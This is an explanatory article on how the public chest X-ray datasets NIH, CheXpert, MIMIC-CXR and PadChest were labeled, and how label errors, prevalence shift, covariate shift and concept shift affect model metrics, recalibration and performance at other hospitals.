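| Method | Medical dictionaries and grammar rules | Phrase list and grammar rules | CheXpert's labeler and a similar one, NegBio | Physicians for 27% of studies, a neural network for the rest |
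| Text | Reports, which NIH has not released | Impression | Impression if there is one, otherwise findings or the last section | Description of the image |
| Possible labels | Present or absent | Present, absent, uncertain or blank | Present, absent, uncertain or blank | Present or absent |
| Meaning of "No Finding" or "normal" | None of 14 listed findings | None of 12 listed findings present or uncertain | None of 12 listed findings present or uncertain | None of 193 findings and diagnoses |

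Irvin and colleagues built CheXpert's labeler to work in three stages. It first searches the impression section of each report for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain by applying rules to the grammar of the sentence, and counts the mention as positive if no rule matches. Finally, it combines the mentions of each finding into one label. It marks the finding as present if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and absent if all are negative. If the impression doesn't mention the finding, the label is blank.

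The labeler checks for some phrases that express uncertainty, including "cannot exclude", before it looks for negations. Otherwise, a rule that treats "exclude" as a negation would mark the pneumothorax in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as absent. The labeler also marks vague statements as uncertain, such as "heart size is stable", which could describe a normal or an enlarged heart.

Wang and colleagues labeled the NIH images by using two existing programs, MetaMap and DNorm, to find disease names in the radiology reports, and added their own rules for negation. Irvin and colleagues ran this method and their own on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labeled by hand. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a method finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

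The NIH method found mentions of effusion about as well as CheXpert's labeler (0.985 against 0.996) but was much worse at finding mentions of pneumonia (0.660 against 0.992). It was also worse at recognising when a report ruled out a finding, scoring 0.526 against 0.833 for atelectasis and zero against 0.909 for cardiomegaly. But the comparison favours CheXpert's labeler, because Irvin and colleagues designed it around Stanford's reports. The comparison also doesn't measure how many of the NIH labels are wrong, and outsiders can't repeat the test on the NIH reports.

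PadChest's physicians labeled 22,120 different sentences from 27,593 reports. Bustos and colleagues then trained a neural network on these sentences and used it to label the other 82,338 reports. On 500 new sentences, the network's F1 score was 0.94 when every label assignment counted equally, but only 0.49 when each label counted equally, because it did well on common labels and poorly on many rare ones.

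The section of the report used for labelling affects how many findings get a label. CheXpert's labels come from the impression, which summarises the most important findings, so a mildly enlarged heart mentioned only in the description is left blank. PadChest's labels come from the description and cover much more, including scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine), which is labelled in 5,610 studies. Scoliosis alone prevents a PadChest study from counting as normal, but it doesn't rule out "No Finding" in CheXpert. PadChest counts 34% of its studies as normal, and that share would probably be larger under CheXpert's definition.

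Follow-up X-rays also cause differences. In 10,140 PadChest studies (9%), a radiologist wrote that something had not changed without saying what it was, so the team labeled these studies "unchanged". Bustos and colleagues note that this is common when hospital patients are X-rayed repeatedly, and they advise users to fill in the finding from an earlier study or remove the label. Anyone who simply counts effusion labels will miss some of the sickest patients. CheXpert's labeler has a similar weakness. If a radiologist writes only "no change since yesterday" in the impression, the labeler assigns "No Finding" because no disease is mentioned.

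PadChest also separates some findings that other datasets may count together. Another 4,542 of its studies have a label for a blunted costophrenic angle, where the normally sharp lower corner of the lung looks rounded. A small effusion or old scarring can cause this. Researchers use the term "concept shift" for such differences in what counts as a finding.

### Uncertain and unmentioned findings

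Most models need a yes or no for every finding, so researchers have to convert the other labels, and they usually change blanks to "no". Irvin and colleagues do this in their table of prevalences, where the negative column includes every study that didn't mention the finding.

Uncertain labels are harder to convert because there are so many of them. Here are the shares of CheXpert's studies:

| Finding | Present | Uncertain | Prevalence if uncertain counts as present |
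| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Consolidation | 6.8% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| Atelectasis | 15.6% | 15.7% | 31.3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.3% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Edema | 26.1% | 6.2% | 32.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 40.3% | 5.0% | 45.4% |
| Pneumothorax | 9.2% | 1.4% | 10.6% |

The choice of how to count uncertain labels changes the prevalence of pneumonia more than fourfold. Radiologists are often unsure about pneumonia because the image alone can't confirm it, whereas they can usually see whether there is air around the lung. Counting uncertain labels as present would widen the gap in consolidation prevalence between CheXpert and NIH from 2 percentage points to about 15. In Badawy and colleagues' main table, adjusting for age and sex changes that gap by half a percentage point.

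PadChest's rule is closer to counting uncertain findings as present. When a radiologist listed several possible diagnoses, the physicians labeled all of them. A report suggesting either pneumonia or edema therefore counts as both in PadChest, while CheXpert's labeler would normally mark both as uncertain. This may be why PadChest appears to have twice as much pneumonia as CheXpert, even though its patients seem to have been less ill. If uncertain labels are counted as positive, CheXpert has twice as much pneumonia as PadChest.

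Irvin and colleagues tested several ways to train a model with uncertain labels. They ignored these labels, counted them all as absent or all as present, treated "uncertain" as a separate answer, or replaced each uncertain label with the prediction of a model trained without them. They tested the resulting models on their 200 validation studies. The three radiologists who labeled these studies could also choose "uncertain", but they had to say whether the finding was likely or unlikely, and the team converted these answers to present or absent.

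No method was best for every finding. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as present gave an AUROC of 0.858, and counting them as absent gave 0.811. For consolidation, counting them as absent scored higher, at 0.932 versus 0.899. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so 200 studies are too few to show which choice is better. Using different rules for different findings is still reasonable, since "possible atelectasis" may usually turn out to be atelectasis while "possible consolidation" may not. Models trained under different rules are effectively trained on different labels, even when the images are the same.

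### What radiologists found when they checked the labels

Several groups of radiologists have re-examined the NIH images. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, compared samples of the labels with the images for *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020). She found that the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than suggested by the dataset's documentation, which had compared the labels with the text of reports.

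For a 2018 competition on detecting pneumonia, the Radiological Society of North America had radiologists annotate 30,000 NIH images. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe the work in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset*. The organisers chose the images so that half had an NIH label of pneumonia, infiltration or consolidation. The radiologists marked a possible pneumonia in only 6,012 (23%) of the 26,684 images released for training. Some of this drop is expected, because infiltration and consolidation can have causes other than pneumonia.

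Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2020) relabeled 4,374 NIH images for *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*. At least three radiologists read each image and discussed any disagreements. The team used four broad categories: pneumothorax, nodule or mass, airspace opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung) and fracture. Fracture isn't among the 14 NIH labels, so an image with a broken rib can correctly have the NIH label "No Finding".

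More recently, Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the label:

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist A | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist B | CheXpert, radiologist A | CheXpert, radiologist B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
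| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| "Lung cancer" | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 52% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

The last category, lung cancer, makes the labels look less accurate than they are. The datasets have no lung cancer label, and Rafferty and Rajan renamed "lung lesion" to "lung cancer". Lung lesions also include harmless nodules and scars, so a radiologist could reject "lung cancer" even when the original label was right. Without this category, agreement rises to between 52% and 65%.

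That is still low, although the audit doesn't measure the error rate of the whole datasets, because it includes as many images of pneumonia as of effusion, which is far more common. With only 20 images per label, one image changes a result by five percentage points. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about 20% of the images, so some of these labels concern findings that are hard to see.

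Rafferty and Rajan then compared the disputed labels with the original reports. In CheXpert, 70 images had a label that at least one radiologist rejected, and the report supported the radiologist for 64 of them. For MIMIC-CXR, they give a total of 71 disputed images, but their breakdown adds up to 74, with the report supporting the radiologist for 61, the label for 8 and neither for 5. So in most cases, the original radiologist had probably described the image correctly and the labeler had misread the report. In one example, the impression reads "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the image was labeled positive for pneumonia.

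Zhang and colleagues checked the "No Finding" label on a larger scale. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports with this label, without seeing the images, and agreed with the label for only 64.1% of them. The label was most accurate for people aged 18 to 39 and least accurate for those aged 80 or over. Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists agreed with the label more often, but they judged only 20 such images per dataset, and an image may not show everything that its report mentions.

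These errors could explain much of the gap between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. In MIMIC-CXR, 39.7% of images are labeled "No Finding". If 64.1% of those labels are right, about 25% of the images are correctly labeled "No Finding", which would cut the gap with CheXpert from 30 percentage points to about 15. This estimate is rough because Zhang and colleagues chose similar numbers of reports from each sex and racial group, and because some images without the label should have had it.

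CheXpert's "No Finding" labels also contain errors, but probably fewer than MIMIC-CXR's. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the labeler's F1 score for "No Finding" was 0.769 on Stanford's reports and 0.543 on MIMIC-CXR's. The labeler's phrases and rules came from Stanford and seem less suited to how radiologists write in Boston, where MIMIC-CXR was collected.

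## What does a change in prevalence or patient mix do to a model?

Pleural effusion may be more common in one dataset than in another because the patients are sicker or older, or because the labels follow different rules. Each of these differences affects a model differently, and a correction that works for one can worsen the effect of another.

### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Let x stand for an image and y for its label, with y = 1 if the finding is present and y = 0 if it is absent. A dataset is a sample from the joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of image and label. There are two ways to split it:

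p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The distribution p(x) describes how common each kind of image is, and a model tries to learn p(y | x), the chance that an image of a given kind has the label. The prevalence is p(y), and p(x | y) describes what images look like with and without the finding.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Chest X-ray case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | A hospital buys a new X-ray machine or starts to see older patients |
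| Prior shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | p(x), in the simplest case | Two hospitals label the same hazy patch differently |

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common causes of covariate shift.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens its account of prior shift with the example of a chest X-ray model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, the model classifies 5% of patients as having the disease.

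Prior shift also changes p(y | x), but only as a consequence of the change in prevalence. During an epidemic, the same hazy patch is more likely to be pneumonia than it was before, so the model's old probabilities are too low. Covariate shift can also change the prevalence, because a hospital that sees more old people will usually see more effusions. A difference in prevalence is therefore not enough to tell which kind of shift caused it.

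Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would change if someone edited the image. A laboratory result would not change, because the disease causes both the result and the appearance of the image, so prior shift is a natural assumption. A radiologist's report might well change, though it may also reflect blood tests or other results the radiologist knew about. All four datasets take their labels from reports, so prior shift is at best an approximation for them.

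### The same model, with less reliable positive calls

Suppose a model detects effusion with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% at every hospital. Only the prevalence differs:

| Per 1,000 images | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH | PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images with an effusion | 400 | 237 | 119 | 78 |
| Correct positive calls | 320 | 190 | 95 | 62 |
| False positive calls | 60 | 76 | 88 | 92 |
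| Positive calls that are right | 84% | 71% | 52% | 40% |
| Negative calls that are wrong | 13% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

The share of positive calls that are correct, called the positive predictive value or precision, falls from 84% at CheXpert's prevalence to 52% at NIH's, because fewer images show an effusion and more images without one can cause false alarms. Negative calls become more reliable as the finding becomes rarer.

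Changes in prevalence affect a model most severely in screening. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension* considers a model that detects high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, a condition that affects less than 1% of the people screened. If the model gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, it produces about ten false positives for every true one. Testing the model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not show this problem.

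### Which metrics move with prevalence

Only some common metrics depend on prevalence. The table uses the same model. The AUROC and AUPRC require a whole curve instead of one threshold, so their values in the table are based on an assumed smooth curve. It passes through the model's operating point, and the false positive rate along it equals the sensitivity raised to the power 10.3.

| Metric | At CheXpert's prevalence (40.0%) | At NIH's prevalence (11.9%) |
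| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| AUPRC | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The AUROC compares images with the finding to images without it, one pair at a time, so it doesn't matter how many of each there are. Precision does depend on those numbers, and the F1 score combines precision with sensitivity:

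F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

When the finding becomes rarer, the true positives and false negatives shrink together while the false positives grow, so the score falls.

The AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. A lower prevalence reduces precision at each sensitivity (except where there are no false positives), so the area shrinks even though the model ranks images just as well. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which for effusion is 0.40 in CheXpert and 0.12 in NIH. An AUPRC of 0.50 would therefore be poor in CheXpert but much better than guessing in NIH.

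Accuracy is also misleading. This model's accuracy rises slightly at NIH's prevalence, but a model that never reported an effusion would be almost as accurate, at 88%. At PadChest's prevalence, the model that never reported an effusion would be more accurate, at 92% compared with 89%.

### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

If the shift is purely a prior shift, there is an exact correction that doesn't require retraining. It uses odds, which are the probability of the finding divided by the probability of its absence. By Bayes' rule, with π for the prevalence:

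odds of the finding, given the image = π / (1 − π) × p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)

The last fraction compares how typical the image is of patients with the finding and of patients without it. Prior shift leaves that fraction alone, so only the first part needs replacing:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

For a model that moves from CheXpert to NIH, the multiplier is (0.119 / 0.881) / (0.400 / 0.600), or about 0.20. A predicted probability of 0.50 means odds of 1. The new odds are 0.20, and the new probability is 0.20 / 1.20 = 0.17. Predicted probabilities of 0.20 and 0.95 become 0.05 and 0.79. The images keep the same ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change.

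An old score of 0.83 becomes 0.50 after correction. A hospital that wants to call an image positive when an effusion is more likely than not should therefore raise the threshold on the uncorrected scores from 0.50 to 0.83. This would reduce false alarms but miss more effusions. If missing an effusion is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold on the corrected scale is 0.20, because the expected harm of the two mistakes is equal there.

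### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that images of patients with the finding look the same in both places, as do images of patients without it. Neither assumption is quite true of these datasets. For example, an effusion often looks different in CheXpert than in PadChest because more of CheXpert's patients were lying down. Castro and colleagues use the term "manifestation shift" for a change in how a disease manifests in the body, and they warn that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about the difference.

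Images without an effusion also differ between the datasets. In CheXpert, they often show tubes or signs of other diseases that a model could mistake for an effusion. If the model's false positive rate on NIH's images were 5% instead of 10%, 68% of its positive calls there would be correct, rather than 52%.

Correcting a model's probabilities for prevalence can introduce errors when hospitals label disease differently. If two hospitals have identical patients, but one labels every effusion and the other labels only large ones, the labelled prevalence is lower at the second hospital. The correction would therefore lower the probability for every image, but only the probabilities for small effusions should fall, because a large effusion is just as likely to be labelled at either hospital.

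In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue that such concept shift is a major obstacle for chest X-ray models. When they compared the NIH labels with labels experts later gave the same images, the F1 score for pneumonia was only about 0.10.

They also trained a network with a separate output for each combination of five datasets and 18 findings. Each output had its own weights on the same 1,024 image features. They then added a penalty that pushed the weights for the same finding in different datasets towards each other. The weights for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still didn't merge.

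A prior shift alone wouldn't explain this. It multiplies all the odds by the same number, which a network can match by adding a constant to its output without changing any weights. The differences could come from the meaning of the labels, cues specific to each hospital, or too few examples of a finding. The correction is probably safer for effusion than for pneumonia or nodules.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

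A hospital that starts to use a model may not know how common effusion is among its X-rays. It can estimate this from the model's own answers, again assuming a prior shift. The simplest estimate starts from the share of images that the model calls positive:

share called positive = sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence gives:

π = (share called positive − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

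At NIH's prevalence, the example model would classify 18.3% of images as positive, which is much higher than the true prevalence. Correcting for the model's sensitivity (0.80) and false-positive rate (0.10) gives the true prevalence, (0.183 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.119.

Lipton and colleagues extended this method to many classes and proved that its estimates approach the true values as the number of images grows. The model can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as its predictions carry some information about the label. The formula divides by zero if the model's sensitivity equals its false positive rate, and when the two are close, small errors in either change the estimate a lot. If the example model called only 9% of images positive, the estimated prevalence would be −1.4%. In a large sample, a negative estimate would suggest that the false positive rate had changed, contrary to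 the assumption.

An earlier method by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, uses the predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no calls. It begins with the training prevalence and repeats two steps:

1. Correct the probability of every new image for the current estimate of prevalence.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate.

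Suppose the example model gives only two probabilities, 0.84 for images it calls positive and 0.13 for the others. Both are correct at CheXpert's prevalence. On images with NIH's prevalence, the prevalence estimate falls from 40% to 26%, then 19%, then 16%, and eventually settles at 12%.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of medical measurements, none of them images. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of cases from two classes and tested them where one class made up 20%:

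| | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Liver disorders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence estimated from probabilities | 24.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| Prevalence estimated from yes-or-no calls | 31.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| Accuracy without correction | 67.4% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy after correction from probabilities | 76.3% | 92.0% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy with the true prevalence | 78.3% | 92.6% | 79.1% |

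The correction captured most of the possible gain for diabetes and liver disorders, even though the prevalence estimates were off by nearly five percentage points. There was little to gain for breast cancer, because the classes were already easy to tell apart. The method needs reasonably accurate probabilities to start with. In a separate test on artificial data, correcting when the prevalence hadn't changed lowered accuracy very slightly, so the team recommends first using a statistical test to check for a change.

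### Tests on medical images

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, studied the problem in 30 medical image tasks, including several with X-rays. They developed their models using test data with equal numbers of each class, then applied them to samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

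The models' probabilities became less accurate as the prevalence moved away from its original value. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, wasn't enough. For a yes-or-no finding, it leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged, but a move from CheXpert to NIH requires lowering it to 0.17. Godau and colleagues added a constant to the scores and weighted the classes by their expected prevalence, which kept the calibration error close to zero. When all mistakes carried the same penalty, this reduced the average penalty for the models' decisions by 25%.

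Thresholds tuned on the original data didn't carry over to the new prevalence. F1 scores changed by as much as 0.46 between the original and new test data, while the AUROC remained stable. Correcting the probabilities didn't make every metric comparable, and accuracy still differed by up to 0.41. Few researchers seem to account for this. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating a model, and about three quarters didn't report how they turned scores into decisions.

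In these experiments, Godau and colleagues supplied the new prevalence, sometimes with deliberate errors. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), a longer version of the work, reports that the prevalence can also be estimated reliably from the data. But both versions probably show the correction at its best, because the team created the shifts by drawing different numbers of images from each class of the same dataset. The images within a class and the meaning of the labels therefore stayed the same, whereas both change in a move from Stanford to Alicante.

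### When the patients change

A change in patient mix can lower the AUROC even if the model and the disease stay the same. Consider 1,000 patients, half of them old and half young, and a model that sees only their age. It gives each patient the prevalence in their age group as a score:

| | With the finding | Without the finding | Model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 200 | 300 | 0.40 |
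| Young | 50 | 450 | 0.10 |

There are 250 × 750 = 187,500 pairs of one patient with the finding and one without it. In 90,000 pairs, the patient with the finding is old and the other is young, so the model orders them correctly. In another 82,500, both patients are in the same age group and their scores are tied, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (90,000 + 41,250) / 187,500 = 0.70.

Yet the model gives all old patients the same score, and all young patients the same score, so its AUROC within either group is 0.50. It can't distinguish a 75-year-old with an effusion from one without. At a hospital where 90% of patients were old, its overall AUROC would fall to 0.56. A real model also uses signs of disease, but any part of its AUROC that comes from age depends on the patient mix in the same way. Reporting the AUROC within age groups would show how well the model distinguishes patients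 of similar age.

This example is a pure covariate shift, since the chance of the finding at a given age doesn't change. The overall prevalence rises from 25% to 37% at the hospital with more old patients, but the model's probabilities are still right. Applying the odds correction for the higher prevalence would raise the score for old patients from 0.40 to 0.54, although only 40% of them have the finding.

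Covariate shift causes other problems when the new hospital has patients unlike any in the training data. CheXpert, unlike NIH, has almost no images of children. Even if the relation between image and label were the same everywhere, a model trained on CheXpert would have almost no chance to learn it for children. Castro and colleagues point out that a model's performance on such cases is not guaranteed.

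A finding can also be more strongly associated with a group of patients in the training set than at the new hospital. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) created clinical datasets in which prevalence differed between women and men. They tried training methods designed to ignore such associations, but none produced fairer models than ordinary training without reducing overall performance.

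### Telling the shifts apart

Researchers disagree about how freely to use the odds correction. Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try, even if the shift isn't purely a prior shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that such a correction can badly damage calibration when the cause is a covariate shift. The age example supports the warning, so it makes sense to check the type of shift before applying the correction.

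Roschewitz and colleagues developed a way to identify the type of shift without new labels. Their method compares the new images with a reference set, using both the task model's predictions and general features from an encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers. If it detects a difference, it estimates the new prevalence and resamples the reference set to match. If the features of the two sets then agree, prior shift is enough to explain the change. If they still differ, there is a covariate shift, and a further comparison of the predictions shows whether the prevalence changed too.

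The method needs both comparisons. Comparing predictions alone detected fewer than 5% of changes in the sex ratio in chest X-rays. Comparing features alone missed more than half of the changes in prevalence, averaged over chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. With 1,000 new images, the full method correctly identified 95% of pure prior shifts across these image types. When the sex ratio and prevalence changed together, it was correct 97% of the time on NIH images that radiologists had relabeled for pneumonia, but 75% of the time on PadChest.

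However, the method can't detect every concept shift. If two hospitals had the same images and differed only in how they labeled them, the unlabeled images wouldn't reveal the difference. To find it, someone would have to label a sample from both hospitals by the same rules.

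## How much accuracy do models lose on another hospital's dataset?

A chest X-ray model usually loses 0.01 to 0.13 in AUROC when researchers test it on another hospital's dataset. The loss depends on the finding, the two hospitals and who labeled the test images. One recent study reports much larger losses, with many models no better than guessing, but its results are hard to reconcile with those of other studies.

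### The first full grid

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had already tested pneumonia models across three hospital systems. A year later, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, covered all four public datasets. They trained the same network, a DenseNet-121, on each dataset and tested every model on all four. They used only frontal images, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and counted uncertain labels as negative. The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight labels that the datasets share:

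| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.834 | 0.682 | 0.741 | 0.793 |
| CheXpert | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.816 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| PadChest | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.830 |

Loss can be measured across a row of this grid, by comparing a model's score on its own dataset with its scores on the others, or within a column, by comparing models trained elsewhere with the one trained on that dataset. Differences in difficulty between datasets can distort the row comparison. The CheXpert model scores 0.804 on CheXpert and 0.816 on PadChest, but PadChest may be an easier test. In the column comparison, the CheXpert model scores 0.014 lower on PadChest than the model trained there. The average loss by column over the 12 external tests is 0.06, with a range from 0.007 (MIMIC-CXR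 model on PadChest) to 0.128 (PadChest model on CheXpert).

The NIH model is 0.12 worse than the local model on CheXpert, while the CheXpert model is only 0.04 worse than the local model on NIH. Pooch and colleagues concluded that CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are more representative and that researchers should prefer them for training. That may be right, but these two datasets also supplied about twice as many frontal images as the others, and they share a labeler, which should help a model trained on one perform well on the other.

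PadChest probably worked poorly as a training set because it had too few examples of some labels. Its training part contained only 127 images with edema and 163 with pneumothorax, compared with 34,066 and 12,583 in CheXpert. Even when tested on PadChest, the model trained on it was the best for only two of the eight labels.

Averaging over the same 12 tests gives the loss for each finding:

| Label | Model from the same dataset | Models from other datasets | Loss |
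| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 0.864 | 0.775 | 0.089 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.875 | 0.798 | 0.076 |
| Pneumonia | 0.766 | 0.698 | 0.067 |
| "No Finding" | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.056 |
| Edema | 0.883 | 0.831 | 0.052 |
| Consolidation | 0.805 | 0.758 | 0.047 |
| Atelectasis | 0.774 | 0.735 | 0.038 |

Pneumonia has the lowest score on other hospitals' datasets, but its score is also the lowest on the dataset the model was trained on. Cardiomegaly loses more than pneumonia but still has a much higher score. Without the PadChest-trained models, the loss for pneumothorax falls to 0.056 and cardiomegaly has the largest loss, at 0.063.

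### Findings that transfer and findings that don't

Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020 with 18 findings and one frontal image per patient. For each dataset, they trained three DenseNets from different starting points and averaged the results. Cardiomegaly, edema and effusion transferred best between datasets. Atelectasis, consolidation, emphysema, hernia and lung opacity transferred reasonably well. Infiltration transferred worst, especially between NIH and PadChest. For pneumonia, the NIH model did poorly on the other datasets, and the other models did poorly on NIH but well on other datasets.

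This ranking is based on how high the scores were on other datasets, not how far they fell, so cardiomegaly can still rank above most findings despite its large loss in the 2019 grid.

Cohen and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores so that the best threshold on the dataset under test was 0.5. If the best threshold had been 0.8, a score of 0.79 became just under 0.5 and counted as negative. Badly placed thresholds therefore can't explain their results. The rescaling hardly affects the AUROC, but it matters for their second experiment, which compared different models' yes-or-no predictions.

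Agreement between models was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Models trained on the same dataset from different starting points had kappas between 0.75 and 0.86. For models trained on different datasets, agreement often didn't correspond to accuracy. Two models could both have a high AUROC for a finding and still disagree about many images, or agree closely while both scored poorly.

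### Do the labels explain the loss?

Cohen and colleagues argued from these results that the labels change between hospitals more than the images do. Over half of the findings transferred well, while the rest gave very uneven results. A new scanner or a different group of patients affects the whole image, so either should affect all findings. They thought it more likely that the criteria for infiltration and pneumonia differ between datasets.

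A shortage of examples can't explain why models' predictions transferred well to other datasets for edema but not for infiltration. The NIH images in the study included only 82 with edema, compared with 3,604 with infiltration. The PadChest images included 108 with edema and 4,438 with infiltration.

A change in the images may not affect all findings equally. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, found that sharper input images helped most with small lesions and findings that depend on a fine boundary, but made little difference for large structures. If another hospital's images are blurrier, a model could therefore miss nodules while still detecting enlarged hearts.

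The mix of patients can also affect accuracy on some findings more than others. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained on CheXpert and tested on NIH. They found that two or more findings appear together much more often in CheXpert than in NIH. A model trained on CheXpert could learn to recognise edema partly from an accompanying effusion, and would lose that cue on NIH images.

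A better test would keep the training data, the network and the second hospital the same and change only the labels. Two studies seven years apart come close. The NIH-trained DenseNet-121 in the 2019 grid scored 0.682 on CheXpert, with labels from software. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH. They tested it on 720 frontal CheXpert images that panels of three or five radiologists had labeled, and it scored 0.824:

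| NIH-trained DenseNet-121 | Software labels (2019) | Radiologists' labels (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean AUROC on NIH | 0.834 | 0.857 |
| Mean AUROC on CheXpert | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Loss | 0.152 | 0.033 |
| Edema on CheXpert | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The comparison is imperfect because the two means don't cover the same eight labels and the newer model used larger images. But the newer model was only slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, so better training probably explains little of the gain on CheXpert. Much of the drop in accuracy in 2019 seems to have come from the labels used to score the model.

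Some models have also done well on external datasets. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, 2021) tested eight models that different groups had entered in the CheXpert competition on an external dataset, without further training. Five did significantly better than radiologists, and none did significantly worse. Cohen and colleagues found that pneumothorax models trained on other datasets did well on NIH images that radiologists had relabeled. However, every model did very badly on fractures in the same images, so expert labels don't ensure good results for every finding, though only 60 of the images showed a fracture.

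Cohen and colleagues suggested that better labelling software may not help, because radiologists follow different schools of thought. Three radiologists who relabeled the same NIH images did disagree on 10% of them for airspace opacity and 6% for nodule or mass. But the argument also relies on two labelling programs whose answers on MIMIC-CXR differed by at most 2.6%, and two similar programs can make the same mistakes. In the audit by Rafferty and Rajan, the original report usually supported the radiologist who had rejected the software's label, so software errors probably matter as well.

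Any comparison with a model trained on local data favors that model, because repeating its own labeler's errors is scored as correct. This is also why the two early studies give opposite advice. Pooch and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on local images, while Cohen and colleagues warn that this may only teach it local bias.

### Training on two hospitals

Adding a second hospital to the training data doesn't remove the loss. In a 2021 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together and tested them on PadChest. The mean AUROC over eight labels was 0.862, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on PadChest. For models trained on pneumonia alone, the gap was almost four times as large, at 0.718 against 0.841. Seven training methods designed to make models ignore differences between hospitals brought no consistent improvement. The best of them for pneumonia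 reached 0.756 but did no better than ordinary training on the eight labels.

In *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling* (2021), Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues trained models on two of four datasets, used a third to choose the best version of the model and tested it on the fourth. With ordinary training, the average AUROC over six combinations of datasets was 0.86 for effusion, 0.85 for cardiomegaly, 0.83 for edema and 0.76 for consolidation. Taking equal numbers of images from both training datasets at each step raised all four averages by 0.03 to 0.04.

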